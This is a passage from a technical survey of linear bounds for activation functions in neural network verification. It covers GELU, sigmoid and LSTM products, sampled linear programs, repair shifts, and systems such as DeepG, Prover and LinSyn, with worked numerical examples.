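Shi and colleagues derived upper and lower lines for GELU in α,β-CROWN. On an interval entirely on one side of zero, GELU's curvature changes sign at most once, and they treat it like an S-shaped function. If l < 0 < u, they use the chord as the upper line and a tangent as the lower line. Two binary searches find the points of tangency whose tangents pass through the left and right ends of the graph. The tangent at any point between these two is a sound lower line.

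Their chord is sound on every interval that contains zero, despite the concave tails, and a short argument shows why.

1. To the left of its minimum at −0.75, GELU is falling, so on any part of the interval there it is at or below its value at l. The chord starts at that value and rises, so it is above the curve.
2. GELU(x) − x equals GELU(−x). Subtracting x from both the curve and the chord therefore turns the right-hand side into a mirror image of the left-hand side, and step 1 covers everything to the right of 0.75.
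3. Between −0.75 and 0.75, GELU is convex. The chord is at or above it at both ends of the part that lies in the interval, and so in between as well.

The chord touches the graph on both sides of the midpoint, so it is also optimal. On [−3, 2] it is about 0.3917x + 1.1711. The tangent is a valid lower line if it touches the graph at a point between about −0.98 and 1.18. The midpoint, −0.5, is in this range, so the best lower line is the tangent there, about 0.1325x − 0.0881.

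Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed set of GELU lines in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*. They convert networks to run on encrypted inputs, which requires replacing each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate only within a fixed range. An input that pushes even one neuron outside its range can ruin the output, so they need proven limits on every pre-activation, and tighter limits help.

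Their appendix distinguishes nine cases, named by shape and position, and uses up to three adjustable tangent points. Each tangent point starts at the midpoint of the interval. If the tangent there is not valid, they move the point to the nearest place where it is, as in the rule for S-shaped functions. The resulting line touches the curve on both sides of the midpoint, so it has the smallest gap area.

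Kern, Manino and colleagues report that their bounds are significantly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues before slope optimisation, in which the verifier adjusts the tangent points to tighten the bound on the network's output, but that the difference is minimal afterwards. They give no figures for either comparison. For intervals that contain zero, the earlier upper line was already optimal in area, so any reduction in area must come from the lower lines or from intervals on one side of zero. The minimal difference after optimisation suggests that careful starting lines help most when a verifier doesn't optimise slopes or has little time to do so.

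Other functions need their own case analyses. For the sine, Shi and colleagues first check whether the chord is sound. If it is not and the interval spans several peaks and troughs, they shift each endpoint by a multiple of 2π into a reference cycle, search there for the tangent through that endpoint, and shift the result back.

For products such as xy, which occur in LSTMs and transformers, optimal linear bounds on a box can be found exactly, but they are not unique. On the unit square, the planes 0 and x + y − 1 are both optimal lower bounds. Both have height 0 at the centre, and no sound plane can be higher there because the centre is halfway between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the product is zero. Every mixture of the two planes is equally good by volume, so Shi and colleagues use slope optimisation to choose one.

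Swish, x·s(x), has nearly the same shape as GELU and satisfies the same mirror identity, so the chord is again the best upper line when the interval contains zero. But its curvature changes sign at about ±2.40, the solutions of x·tanh(x/2) = 2, which have to be found numerically. Changing the activation function thus means finding new boundaries between the cases and checking every case again. Mish, another smooth activation function that Biktairov and Deshmukh list as neither convex nor concave, does not satisfy the mirror identity.

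## Solving the linear program on sample points

Each function in the previous section needed its own case analysis. A linear program on sample points needs only values of f, so the same code works for GELU, Mish or a function that nobody has studied. Choose points x₁, …, xₙ in [l, u], evaluate f at each of them, and solve

minimise ac + b over all a and b,
subject to axᵢ + b ≥ f(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

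Paulsen and Wang note that one could apply a nonlinear optimiser directly to the original problem, which has infinitely many constraints, but they found this very slow. They took the idea of sampling from earlier verifiers, including DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues presented in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). DeepG is designed to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when an image is rotated, shifted or rescaled. In DeepG, f is the brightness of one pixel as a function of, say, the angle of rotation. This function depends on the image, so nobody could work out its cases in advance. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) then applied the same approach to the products inside LSTMs.

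### Why the optimum is never too high

The sampled program has the same objective as the original but fewer constraints, so it is a relaxation. Every sound line satisfies the remaining constraints, so the sampled program's minimum is at most the height of the best sound line at c. Adding a sample can only raise this minimum or leave it unchanged.

The envelope criterion gives the same result geometrically. Let F_S be the concave envelope of the sample points alone. The optimum of the sampled program is F_S(c), which is at most F(c) because F is concave and at or above every sample.

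Therefore, even if the optimal line is not useful, multiplying the optimal value by u − l and subtracting the integral of f gives a lower bound on the gap area of every sound line. A verifier that already has a sound line can compare its gap area with this bound to see at most how much improvement is still possible.

The sampled program doesn't constrain the line between samples, so its optimal line may fall below f there and be unsound. The program has an optimum only if c is between the smallest and largest samples, inclusive. If every sample were to the right of c, we could lower the line's height at c without limit by making it steeper.

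### Four samples of the sigmoid

Take the sigmoid on [−2, 4] with samples at −2, 0, 2 and 4. The midpoint is 1, so the program is to minimise a + b subject to

−2a + b ≥ 0.1192,
b ≥ 0.5,
2a + b ≥ 0.8808,
4a + b ≥ 0.9820.

Averaging the second and third constraints gives a + b ≥ 0.6904, so any line that is valid at the samples has a height of at least 0.6904 at the midpoint. The line through the two corresponding samples, 0.1904x + 0.5, has exactly this height, so it is optimal.

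In the dual solution, the samples at 0 and 2 each have weight one half. These weights are not unique, because the sigmoid's symmetry puts the sample at −2 on the same line. Three constraints therefore bind, and weights of one quarter on −2 and three quarters on 2 also give 0.6904. The constraint at 4 is far from binding, since the line's height there is 1.262.

The true optimum is about 0.7311. The sampled line is below the sigmoid between 0 and 2, and at x = 1 it is too low by 0.041. In the worked example with y = s(z) − 0.2z, it would give y ≤ −0.0096z + 0.5, which is at most 0.519 on the interval, but y reaches 0.531. A verifier that used this line without repairing it would wrongly certify that y ≤ 0.52.

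### Height at the midpoint or sum of the gaps

Paulsen and Wang and Biktairov and Deshmukh minimise the exact area, up to constants that do not affect the answer. Balunović and colleagues and Ryou and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the gaps between the line and the function at the samples, or equivalently the average gap. They treat this as an estimate of the area from random samples. The sum simplifies to

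Σ(axᵢ + b − f(xᵢ)) = n(ax̄ + b) − Σf(xᵢ),

where x̄ is the mean of the samples. Minimising the sum of the gaps therefore makes the line as low as possible at x̄ instead of at c.

For evenly spaced samples that include both endpoints, x̄ equals c and the two objectives agree, as in the four-sample example. For random samples, x̄ varies. With 100 independent samples drawn uniformly from [−2, 4], x̄ typically differs from the midpoint by about 0.17. If x̄ is 1.17, the resulting line is close to the tangent at 1.17, whose gap area is 0.504, slightly above the minimum of 0.495.

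The results of the two objectives can differ more when the samples cluster. Adding samples at 3, 3.25, 3.5 and 3.75 to the original four moves x̄ to about 2.19. The midpoint objective still gives the line 0.1904x + 0.5, but minimizing the sum of the gaps gives the line through the samples at 2 and 3, about 0.0718x + 0.7372. The height of this second line at the midpoint c is 0.809, above the true optimum of 0.731. Minimizing the sum of the gaps therefore doesn't guarantee that the result is never above the true optimum at c. This matters for methods that deliberately place samples unevenly, and Biktairov and Deshmukh's adaptive method keeps c in the objective.

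With random samples, the choice between equally good lines can also depend on chance. For the ReLU on [−1, 1], all lower lines αx with α between 0 and 1 are equally good. If the sample mean x̄ is slightly above zero, minimising the sum of the gaps usually gives the line x, and if it is slightly below, the zero line. Two runs on the same neuron can therefore return lines with quite different slopes.

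Averaging the gap over separate parts of the region can give a tighter bound, though. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, divide the region into parts and compute one line for each. Each line minimises the average gap over the samples in its own part but must be valid at every sample in the whole region. On [−2, 4], dividing the interval at 1 and sampling densely gives two upper lines for the sigmoid, close to 0.2041x + 0.5273 and 0.0701x + 0.7489. Taking the lower line at each point leaves a gap area of about 0.13, roughly a quarter of that for the best single line. The verifier must then accept more than one upper line per function, which basic backsubstitution does not.

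### Solving it with general software or a convex hull

A verifier solves this program many times. One of Paulsen and Wang's image classifiers has 5,376 neurons, and each needs an upper and a lower line, so one pass over the network requires solving 10,752 programs. An adaptive method may solve dozens of programs for a single line.

The simplest approach is to solve the program with general linear-programming software. The verifiers of Balunović, Ryou and Paulsen all use Gurobi, a commercial package. This approach needs no special code and also works for functions of several inputs. However, each program has only two unknowns, or three for a product of two inputs, so most of the package's features are unnecessary.

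For functions of one input, we can find an optimal line by computing the upper convex hull of the samples, which is the graph of F_S. We go through the samples from left to right, adding each to a list. After each addition, we check the last three samples on the list. If the middle one is on or below the line through the other two, we remove it and check the new last three. The samples left at the end are the corners of the hull, and the edge above c, extended across the interval, is an optimal line.

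In the four-sample example, this procedure removes 0 when it reaches 2, because the first three samples are on one line, and keeps 2 when it reaches 4. The corners are −2, 2 and 4, and the edge above 1 is the segment from −2 to 2. Since each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, the running time is proportional to n if the samples are already in order.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use a different method in Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG for graphics processors. They prove that an optimal line must pass through at least one sample, so they try every sample. Their formulas are for lower lines, and we mirror them here for upper lines. If the line passes through sample p, its slope must be at least the slope from p to every sample on its right and at most the slope from p to every sample on its left. If these limits conflict, p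 is below the hull and cannot be on an optimal line. Otherwise, the best slope is the smallest allowed when p is to the left of the target point and the largest allowed when p is to the right. Super-DeepG uses DeepG's objective, so its target is x̄, but the same rule works with c.

For p = 2 in the example, the slope to 4 is 0.0506 and the slopes to 0 and −2 are both 0.1904. Since 2 is to the right of the midpoint, the best slope is 0.1904, which gives the optimal line again. For p = 4, the best slope is 0.0506, and the line's height at the midpoint is 0.830, which is higher than the optimal line's.

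This takes about n² slope calculations, far more than the hull method, but they are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. Cohen and colleagues report speedups of up to 526 times for their whole method. Because it also replaces DeepG's repair step, we can't tell from this figure how much of the speedup comes from the new way of solving the linear program. In some settings a faster solver would hardly matter. When Balunović and colleagues certified two large networks, computing all the lines took 25 seconds on average, while the network verifier took 528 seconds per image on one network and 1,652 on the other.

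### Megiddo's method

In the 1980s, Nimrod Megiddo showed how to solve a linear program in time proportional to the number of constraints, provided the number of unknowns is fixed. For two unknowns, we can describe his idea through the function H(m) from the section on optimality, now with its maximum taken over the samples only:

H(m) = max of f(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ − c) over i = 1, …, n.

The aim is to find the slope m that minimises H. The method repeatedly discards samples that cannot determine the answer.

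1. Pair up the samples and compute the slope of the line through each pair.
2. Find the median of these slopes, and evaluate H there. If the maximum comes only from samples to the right of c, the best slope is larger than the median. If it comes only from samples to the left, the best slope is smaller. Otherwise the median is already optimal.
3. Suppose the best slope is larger. In each pair whose own slope is at most the median, the right-hand sample cannot determine H at the best slope, because the left-hand sample gives a larger value there. Discard the right-hand sample. If the best slope is smaller than the median, discard the left-hand sample from each pair whose own slope is at least the median.
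4. Repeat with the remaining samples until so few are left that a direct comparison is easy.

Each round discards about a quarter of the samples, so the total work is proportional to n + (3/4)n + (9/16)n + …, which is less than 4n. The samples do not have to be sorted, and the method extends to more unknowns. Biktairov and Deshmukh point out that solving the program is therefore asymptotically no harder than drawing the sample.

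### Bisection on the height

A simpler method is to guess the height h of the line at c and check whether any slope a keeps the line at or above the function at every sample point. The line is h + a(x − c), so each sample point limits the values a can take.

- A sample to the right of c requires a ≥ (f(xᵢ) − h)/(xᵢ − c).
- A sample to the left of c requires a ≤ (h − f(xᵢ))/(c − xᵢ). The inequality changes direction because xᵢ − c is negative.
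- A sample exactly at c places no limit on a, but it requires h ≥ f(c).

A suitable slope exists when the largest slope required by the samples to the right of c is no greater than the smallest slope allowed by the samples to its left, and h is at least the value of any sample at c. This holds exactly when the point (c, h) is on or above the upper hull of the samples.

Raising h lowers every lower bound on the slope from samples to the right and raises every upper bound from samples to the left. If one height is feasible, every greater height is too, and bisection can therefore find the smallest feasible height. The search can start between the smallest and largest sampled values of f. The largest is always feasible, because a horizontal line at that height lies on or above f at every sample. The optimum cannot be below the smallest sampled value, because by duality it is a weighted average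 of sampled values.

For the four samples of the sigmoid, the first steps are as follows.

| Height tried, h | Largest slope required from the right | Smallest slope allowed from the left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5506 | 0.3302 | 0.0506 | too low |
| 0.7663 | 0.1145 | 0.2157 | passes |
| 0.6585 | 0.2223 | 0.1585 | too low |
| 0.7124 | 0.1684 | 0.1977 | passes |

The optimum is now between 0.6585 and 0.7124. At 0.6904, both slope limits are 0.1904, so only one line remains. Each step takes one pass through the samples and halves the range, so after twenty steps the range is less than a millionth wide. A program that stops early should use the upper end of the range, which has passed the test, with any slope between the limits at that height. The line is then valid at every sample, and its height at c exceeds the optimum by no more than the width of the range.

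This test works only for functions of one input. With two inputs, the samples surround the centre instead of lying to its left or right, and the slope has two components.

### Which solver is fastest

Biktairov and Deshmukh compared four solvers in 2023: Gurobi, SciPy (a free scientific library), and their own implementations of Megiddo's method and bisection. They generated 2,000 problems for each of GELU, Swish and LogLog, an S-shaped function. They drew the ends of each interval uniformly from [−2, 2] and used 500 uniformly distributed sample points per problem.

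Bisection was the fastest method by a clear margin at every accuracy tested, followed by Megiddo's method and then the two general packages. The packages' running times hardly changed with the required accuracy, which Biktairov and Deshmukh think may be due to the time needed to set up elaborate optimisation routines. Bisection needs more steps for greater accuracy, while Megiddo's method finds the exact answer in linear time, but its larger constant factor made it slower at practical accuracies.

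They chose 500 points because their adaptive method typically ends with about that many. They acknowledge that its samples are not uniformly distributed, but consider the differences in speed too large for this to matter. The problems were also easier than one would expect from the names of the functions. Swish is convex on [−2, 2], so its best upper line on any interval there is the chord, and the solution to the sampled program is the line through the first and last samples. The easier problems probably have little effect on the ranking, since bisection makes the same passes through the data whatever the shape of the function.

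The comparison did not include the hull method. If the samples are already sorted, the hull method needs only one pass, while bisection needs twenty or more. However, each bisection pass uses simple operations that a processor can run in parallel.

### What the samples leave untested

More samples bring the optimum closer to its true value. On [−2, 4], with evenly spaced samples that include both ends, the results for the sigmoid are:

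| Number of samples | Optimal height at the midpoint | Shortfall from the true optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6904 | 0.0407 |
| 10 | 0.7261 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.7310 | 0.00004 |

With 10 or 100 samples, the optimal line passes through the two samples nearest the midpoint. The sigmoid is concave there, so it lies above the line between those two samples. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the sample spacing, but the line is still unsound.

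The line can be unsound even when the sampled program's optimal value is exactly right. Seven evenly spaced samples include the midpoint, 1, and give the true optimal value, 0.7311. But every line through the sample at 1 with a slope between about 0.1497 and 0.2040 is optimal for the sampled program, and only the tangent, with slope 0.1966, is sound. Solvers that return a corner of the feasible region choose one of the two extreme slopes. The steeper line falls below the sigmoid by at most 0.0003, and the flatter one by up to 0.012.

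The sample should include both ends of the interval, which adds only two constraints to the linear program. For a convex function such as softplus, the best upper line is the chord, so samples at the two ends are enough to find it exactly. Random samples almost never include the ends. On [−2, 4], the outermost of 100 random samples are on average about 0.06 from the ends, and a line through two samples at those distances is below softplus by about 0.03 at the left end and 0.02 at the right. In the example that Balunović and colleagues use to explain DeepG, the angle ranges from 0 to π/4 ≈ 0.785, but the five random samples range only from 0.1 to 0.7. The lower line passes through the first and last samples, and no constraint keeps it below the function beyond them.

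Ryou and colleagues use 100 random samples for each product in an LSTM, and say that the result is sensitive to where the samples fall. They divide the input region into triangles and sample each separately, partly to reduce the chance of missing an extreme value.

A moderate number of samples may be enough to find a good slope. Balunović and colleagues varied the number of samples and the tolerance of the step that repairs the line, for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%. With 100 samples, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of certified images from 54.8% to 96.5%. Using 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance raised it only another 1.7 percentage points, to 98.2%, while the time to compute the lines rose from 1.2 to 46.1 seconds.

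Balunović and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the gap area of their repaired line comes as close to the minimum as the repair tolerance allows, with high probability. The theorem does not guarantee that the unrepaired line is sound for any particular set of samples, because a continuous function could rise to any height between two neighbouring samples without changing the linear program. To rule this out, a verifier needs more information about f, such as a limit on how fast it can change.

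## Making the sampled line valid between the samples

A line that solves the sampled program usually falls below f somewhere between the samples. We can repair it by raising it. Write

v(x) = f(x) − (ax + b)

for the violation at x, which is positive where the line is too low, and let V be the largest violation on [l, u]. Adding V to the intercept b lifts the line until it just touches the curve, so the repaired line is sound. Adding more than V also gives a sound line, but a looser one. We call the amount added the shift.

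A verifier has to prove that its shift is at least V, which requires an upper bound on V. Evaluating v at many points gives only lower bounds.

### What the shift costs

In the four-sample example, the line for the sigmoid on [−2, 4] was 0.1904x + 0.5. The violation is largest either at an end of the interval or where the sigmoid's slope equals 0.1904. The formula from the worked example, s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 0.1904), gives x ≈ ±1.068, so there are four points to check.

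| x | −2 | −1.068 | 1.068 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation v(x) | 0 | −0.0409 | 0.0409 | −0.2796 |

The shift is therefore 0.0409, and the repaired line is 0.1904x + 0.5409. Its height at the midpoint is 0.7313 (the optimum is 0.7311), and its gap area is 0.4964 (the optimum is 0.4951).

The loss is this small because the sampled program now contributes only the slope. Shifting the line by exactly V gives the smallest sound intercept for that slope, b(m), so the repaired line has height H(m) at the midpoint. The best line on [−2, 4] touches the sigmoid at the midpoint, which makes H smooth at its minimum, so the error in height grows with the square of the error in slope. Here a slope error of 0.0062 raises the height by only 0.0002. When the best line touches the curve on both sides of the midpoint, H has a corner at its minimum, and an error in slope raises the height more. On [−2,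 2], raising the slope from 0.2041 to 0.22 raises the height by 0.032.

The shift also limits how far the repaired line can be from optimal. At the midpoint, the optimal line's height lies between those of the sampled line and the repaired line, which differ by the shift. The repaired line is therefore at most 0.0409 too high there, although the actual excess is far smaller.

In the network with output y = s(z) − 0.2z, the repaired line gives y ≤ −0.0096z + 0.5409, which is at most 0.560. This proves y ≤ 0.6 and no longer supports the false claim that y ≤ 0.52. The area-optimal line gave a tighter bound of 0.541. The two lines have almost the same gap area, but their slopes differ enough to change the output bound by 0.019.

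### Limiting how fast the violation can change

For the sigmoid, we could list every point where the violation might peak. When we can't list these points for a function f, we can still find a valid shift from a limit on how steep f is, called a Lipschitz constant. This is a number L such that, between any two inputs, f changes by at most L times the distance between them.

The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so 1/4 is a Lipschitz constant. Every point of [−2, 4] is within 1 of one of the four samples. Over that distance the sigmoid changes by at most 0.25 and the line by at most 0.1904. The violation at the samples is zero or less, so V is at most 0.44. Shifting the line up by 0.44 is valid but useless, because it puts the line at a height of 1.13 at the midpoint, above the constant line 1, which is a sound upper bound for the sigmoid on any interval.

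Most of the excess in the shift comes from allowing the curve and the line to slope in opposite directions. The sigmoid's slope is between 0 and 0.25, so the slope of v is between −0.1904 and 0.0596, and v changes at a rate of at most 0.1904. Using the upper and lower slope limits separately gives a tighter bound. Between the samples at 0 and 2, where v is zero, v is at most 0.0596x because of the sample on the left and at most 0.1904(2 − x) because of the sample on the right. These two limits cross at x ≈ 1.52, where both are 0.091. The other two gaps between samples give no larger value, so shifting the line up by 0.091 makes it a sound upper bound.

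A verifier has to evaluate v at more points to get closer to 0.0409. These extra points take little compute because they don't enter the linear program.

### DeepG: splitting where the violation may be large

DeepG, the 2019 system for rotated and rescaled images, finds the shift by branch and bound. On a piece of the interval with centre p and half-width r, the violation v is at most v(p) + Lr, where L now only has to bound the absolute slope of v on that piece.

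1. Compute this upper bound for each piece, and record the largest value of v found at any centre.
2. Discard every piece whose upper bound is no more than ε above the recorded value, where ε is a chosen tolerance.
3. Split the remaining piece with the highest upper bound, and repeat for the new pieces.
4. When no pieces are left, shift the line by the recorded value plus ε.

The recorded value is at most V, and no discarded piece can contain a violation more than ε above it. The shift is therefore at least V and at most V + ε.

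Balunović and colleagues obtain L by computing the derivative with interval arithmetic, which works with ranges instead of single numbers and returns a range that contains every possible result. If the range shows that v only rises or only falls on a piece, its maximum there is at one end, and the program needs to keep only that end.

The table shows the procedure applied to the four-sample line with ε = 0.01, starting from the three pieces between the samples. The recorded value, 0.0407, comes from the centre of [0, 2], so the procedure can discard a piece once its upper bound is at most 0.0407 + ε = 0.0507.

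| Piece | v at the centre | Limit on the slope of v | Upper bound on v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | −0.041 | 0.085 | 0.045 | discard |
| [0, 2] | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.126 | split |
| [2, 4] | −0.119 | v only falls | 0, at x = 2 | discard |
| [0, 1] | 0.027 | v only rises | 0.041, at x = 1 | discard |
| [1, 2] | 0.032 | 0.085 | 0.075 | split |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.0496 | discard |
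| [1.5, 2] | 0.019 | v only falls | 0.032, at x = 1.5 | discard |

Seven pieces are enough to prove that a shift of 0.0507 is sound. With this shift, the line's height at the midpoint is 0.741, which is 0.010 above the optimum. Almost all of this excess comes from the tolerance.

For one pixel in the rotation example from the previous section, Balunović and colleagues get the lower line 1.07 − 0.9φ from their five samples of the angle φ. They then search with a tolerance of 0.02 and find a violation of 0.08, so they lower the line by the sum of the two, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

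The tolerance adds directly to the shift, so it can matter more than the number of samples. This explains why Balunović and colleagues certified many more images when they tightened the tolerance at 100 samples in the experiment described earlier. The average distance between the upper and lower lines fell from 0.032 to 0.010, and computing the lines took only 0.1 seconds longer.

The network verifier could prove much more with sloped lines than with constant bounds on each pixel. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while constant bounds from an earlier method with about the same running time certified 7.1%. On a network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, the figures were 91.1% and 1.3%. The advantage was much smaller on a larger network trained to be easy to verify (82.2% against 77.8%),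 but that network classified only 40.2% of images correctly.

Later systems kept the three stages of sampling, solving and shifting. Batten and colleagues combined several lines per pixel with Lipschitz branch and bound, and report resolving up to 32% more verification cases than existing methods. Cohen and colleagues replaced branch and bound, which is poorly suited to a graphics processor because each split depends on earlier results. They cut the interval into N equal pieces, evaluate v at all the centres at once and shift the line by the largest value plus L(u − l)/(2N). Matching a tolerance ε takes at least L(u − l)/(2ε) pieces. In the sigmoid example, where L is 0.173 and ε is 0.01, this is 52 pieces instead of seven.

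The extra work is worthwhile on suitable hardware. For colour images rotated by up to 10 degrees, DeepG and the newer system each certified 65% of images, but DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and the newer system took 7.6. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the linear program is needed, since a shift can make any line sound. They found that it improves precision significantly, but that using more than 10 samples adds little. Increasing N from 250 to 25,000 also helped only marginally. Narrowing the range of angles each line covers helped much more. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, using 1-degree ranges instead of 6-degree ones raised the share certified from 86% to 98%. A curve is closer to straight on a shorter interval, so no repair of a single line over the longer interval could have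 matched this improvement.

### Prover: functions of two inputs

Inside an LSTM, the activation functions are products such as s(x)·tanh(y) and s(x)·y, where s is the sigmoid. The bound is then a plane Ax + By + C over a rectangle instead of a line over an interval. The linear program gains only one unknown, but the largest violation is harder to find.

On an interval, a smooth violation peaks at an end or at an interior point where its derivative is zero. On a rectangle, it can peak at one of the four corners, at a point on one of the four edges where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. That makes nine places to search instead of three, and 3^d with d inputs. Finding the interior points also requires solving several equations at once. Branch and bound still works with more inputs, but the number of pieces needed for a given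 accuracy can grow exponentially with d.

Ryou and colleagues worked out all the candidates for the two LSTM products in their 2020 verifier, Prover. For a lower plane under s(x)·tanh(y), s denotes s(x) and t denotes tanh(y).

- On an edge where x is fixed, the condition is 1 − t² = B/s.
- On an edge where y is fixed, the condition is s(1 − s) = A/t.
- In the interior, s(1 − s)t = A and s(1 − t²) = B must both hold. Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second leaves

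s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0.

This equation has at most four solutions, so there are few candidates to check. The program evaluates the violation at each candidate inside the rectangle and at the corners, then lowers the plane by the largest violation.

The product s(x)·y is simpler. Its Hessian determinant is −(s(1 − s))², which is always negative, so every interior stationary point of the violation is a saddle, not a maximum. On the edges where x is fixed, the product is linear in y, so the violation is largest at a corner. That leaves the edges where y is fixed, on which stationary points satisfy s(1 − s) = A/y.

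In exact arithmetic, the resulting shift equals V, with no tolerance added. However, the method is less general, because a different pair of functions requires new equations, which may have no convenient solution.

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method on a single LSTM cell with one input x in [−1.2, 1.2] and two outputs, h₁ and h₂. They want to prove that h₂ is always larger than h₁. The second output is h₂ = s(o)·tanh(c), where o = 0.5x + 1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and c = s(0.5x + 1)·tanh(0.5x + 1) lies between about 0.227 and 0.767. Their lower bound on h₂ is the plane 0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01.

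The sigmoid and tanh are positive and concave for positive inputs, so h₂ is concave along each axis on this rectangle. The violation of a lower plane is therefore largest at a corner, so checking the four corners is enough to verify the plane.

| Corner (o, c) | h₂ | Plane | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.227) | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.003 |
| (1.6, 0.227) | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.007 |
| (0.4, 0.767) | 0.386 | 0.379 | 0.007 |
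| (1.6, 0.767) | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.110 |

The plane is sound and close to optimal. The centre of the rectangle is halfway between the corners (1.6, 0.227) and (0.4, 0.767), so no sound plane can be higher there than 0.286, the average of h₂ at those two corners. The printed plane, with coefficients rounded to two decimals, has height 0.279 there. The paper gives the range of c as [−0.79, 0.62], but this does not match the example's weights, and the plane would be unsound on that range.

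With planes like this one for every product, backsubstitution gives h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.11, which does not prove the property. Ryou and colleagues prove it by mixing several planes per neuron, as a later section explains.

The experiments compare Prover with POPQORN, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks that finds each plane by a slow gradient-based search. On a digit classifier that reads each image as seven strips, Prover with one plane on each side took 65 seconds per example when the first strip was perturbed, while POPQORN took 2,160. Prover also proved robustness to larger perturbations. The comparison used only ten images because POPQORN takes so long to run.

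One optimal plane per side was not enough for deeper networks. In tests on images cut into four strips, the share of them certified fell from 89% with one LSTM layer to 73% with two and 65% with three.

### LinSyn: checking a guess with a solver

DeepG's search needs a bound on the slope of its function, and Prover needs equations for the function's stationary points. Paulsen and Wang wanted LinSyn to need only the definition of a new activation function. They estimate the shift with a fast method that can be wrong, then check the shifted line with dReal, a solver that can prove a nonlinear inequality has no solution in a box.

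1. Sample the gap between the line and the function, and start from the point where it is smallest.
2. Run L-BFGS-B, a standard local minimiser, from that point. Its estimate of the minimum is typically within 10⁻⁸ of the true value.
3. Raise the line by the estimated violation plus a margin of 10⁻⁶ + 2δ, where δ is dReal's tolerance. In the experiments δ is 10⁻⁷.
4. Use dReal to look for a point where the raised line is no more than δ above the function. If dReal proves that there is none, the line is sound. Otherwise, raise it by another 10⁻⁶ and repeat the check.

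dReal uses interval arithmetic to check the line for violations. For example, the raised line g and the sigmoid s are both increasing, so on a piece [p, q] the line is at least g(p) and the sigmoid is at most s(q). If g(p) − s(q) is greater than δ, the piece contains no violation. Otherwise, dReal divides the piece and tries again. If a piece becomes very small and dReal still can't rule out a violation, it reports the piece as a possible violation, even though the line may be sound there.

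The margin limits how many pieces this check needs. In the four-sample example, the raised line is about a millionth above the sigmoid near x = 1.068. With the simple estimate g(p) − s(q), pieces there must be narrower than about 0.000006, and the whole proof takes a few thousand pieces. If the margin and δ were a hundred times smaller, it would take about ten times as many. The margin barely increases the gap area. Paulsen and Wang report that finding and checking a pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

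LinSyn only returns lines that dReal has verified, so a poor estimate can slow the method but cannot make the result unsound. If the minimiser stopped at the wrong local minimum and underestimated the violation by 0.01, the loop would need about 10,000 more checks. Paulsen and Wang consider this unlikely because activation functions usually have few local minima.

The sampling and the minimiser need only values of the function, but dReal also needs a formula made of operations it supports. Paulsen and Wang found no activation function that lacked such a formula. For a new operation, a user could supply a rule that bounds its output over an interval.

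They compared LinSyn with the standard bounds in AutoLiRPA, a verification framework that splits a function such as Swish into simpler operations and bounds each separately. The table shows six of their nine benchmarks. Each benchmark used 100 random test inputs, excluding those the network misclassified.

| Network | Certified by AutoLiRPA | Certified by LinSyn | AutoLiRPA time (s) | LinSyn time (s) |
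|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 | 796 |
| Digits, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 | 814 |
| Colour images, Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 | 1,077 |
| Colour images, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 | 1,163 |
| Film reviews, LSTM with sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 | 1,074 |
| Film reviews, LSTM with LogLog | 16% | 82% | 1,072 | 2,859 |

The gains are large for Swish and GELU, whose formulas use the same input more than once. There are none for the standard LSTM, where the two factors of each product have different inputs and AutoLiRPA loses little by bounding them separately. LinSyn is many times slower on several networks, mainly because of its two solvers. The next section describes Biktairov and Deshmukh's later comparison of their adaptive method with LinSyn.

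### Rounding

So far we have treated slopes and intercepts as exact real numbers. A computer rounds them to a limited number of digits, which can make a line unsound even if it is sound in exact arithmetic.

If a machine keeps only three decimals, the repaired line 0.19040x + 0.54087 becomes 0.190x + 0.541, which is about 0.0003 below the sigmoid at x = 1.068. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so its errors are far smaller, but even a tiny error can put a line that touches the curve below it.

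Rounding both coefficients up keeps an upper line valid when every x in the interval is positive, but for negative x a larger slope lowers the line, which can make it invalid. Borradaile and Van Hentenryck (2003), in *Safe and Tight Linear Estimators for Global Optimization*, studied how to choose coefficients that keep the line valid despite rounding errors. Hongthong and Kearfott, in *Rigorous Linear Overestimators and Underestimators*, give the resulting rules. For an upper line with exact slope m and intercept b, let m⁻ and m⁺ be machine numbers just below and above m.

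| Interval | Slope | Intercept, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | m⁺ | b |
| u ≤ 0 | m⁻ | b |
| l < 0 < u, with −l ≤ u | m⁺ | b + (m⁺ − m⁻)(−l) |
| l < 0 < u, with −l > u | m⁻ | b + (m⁺ − m⁻)u |

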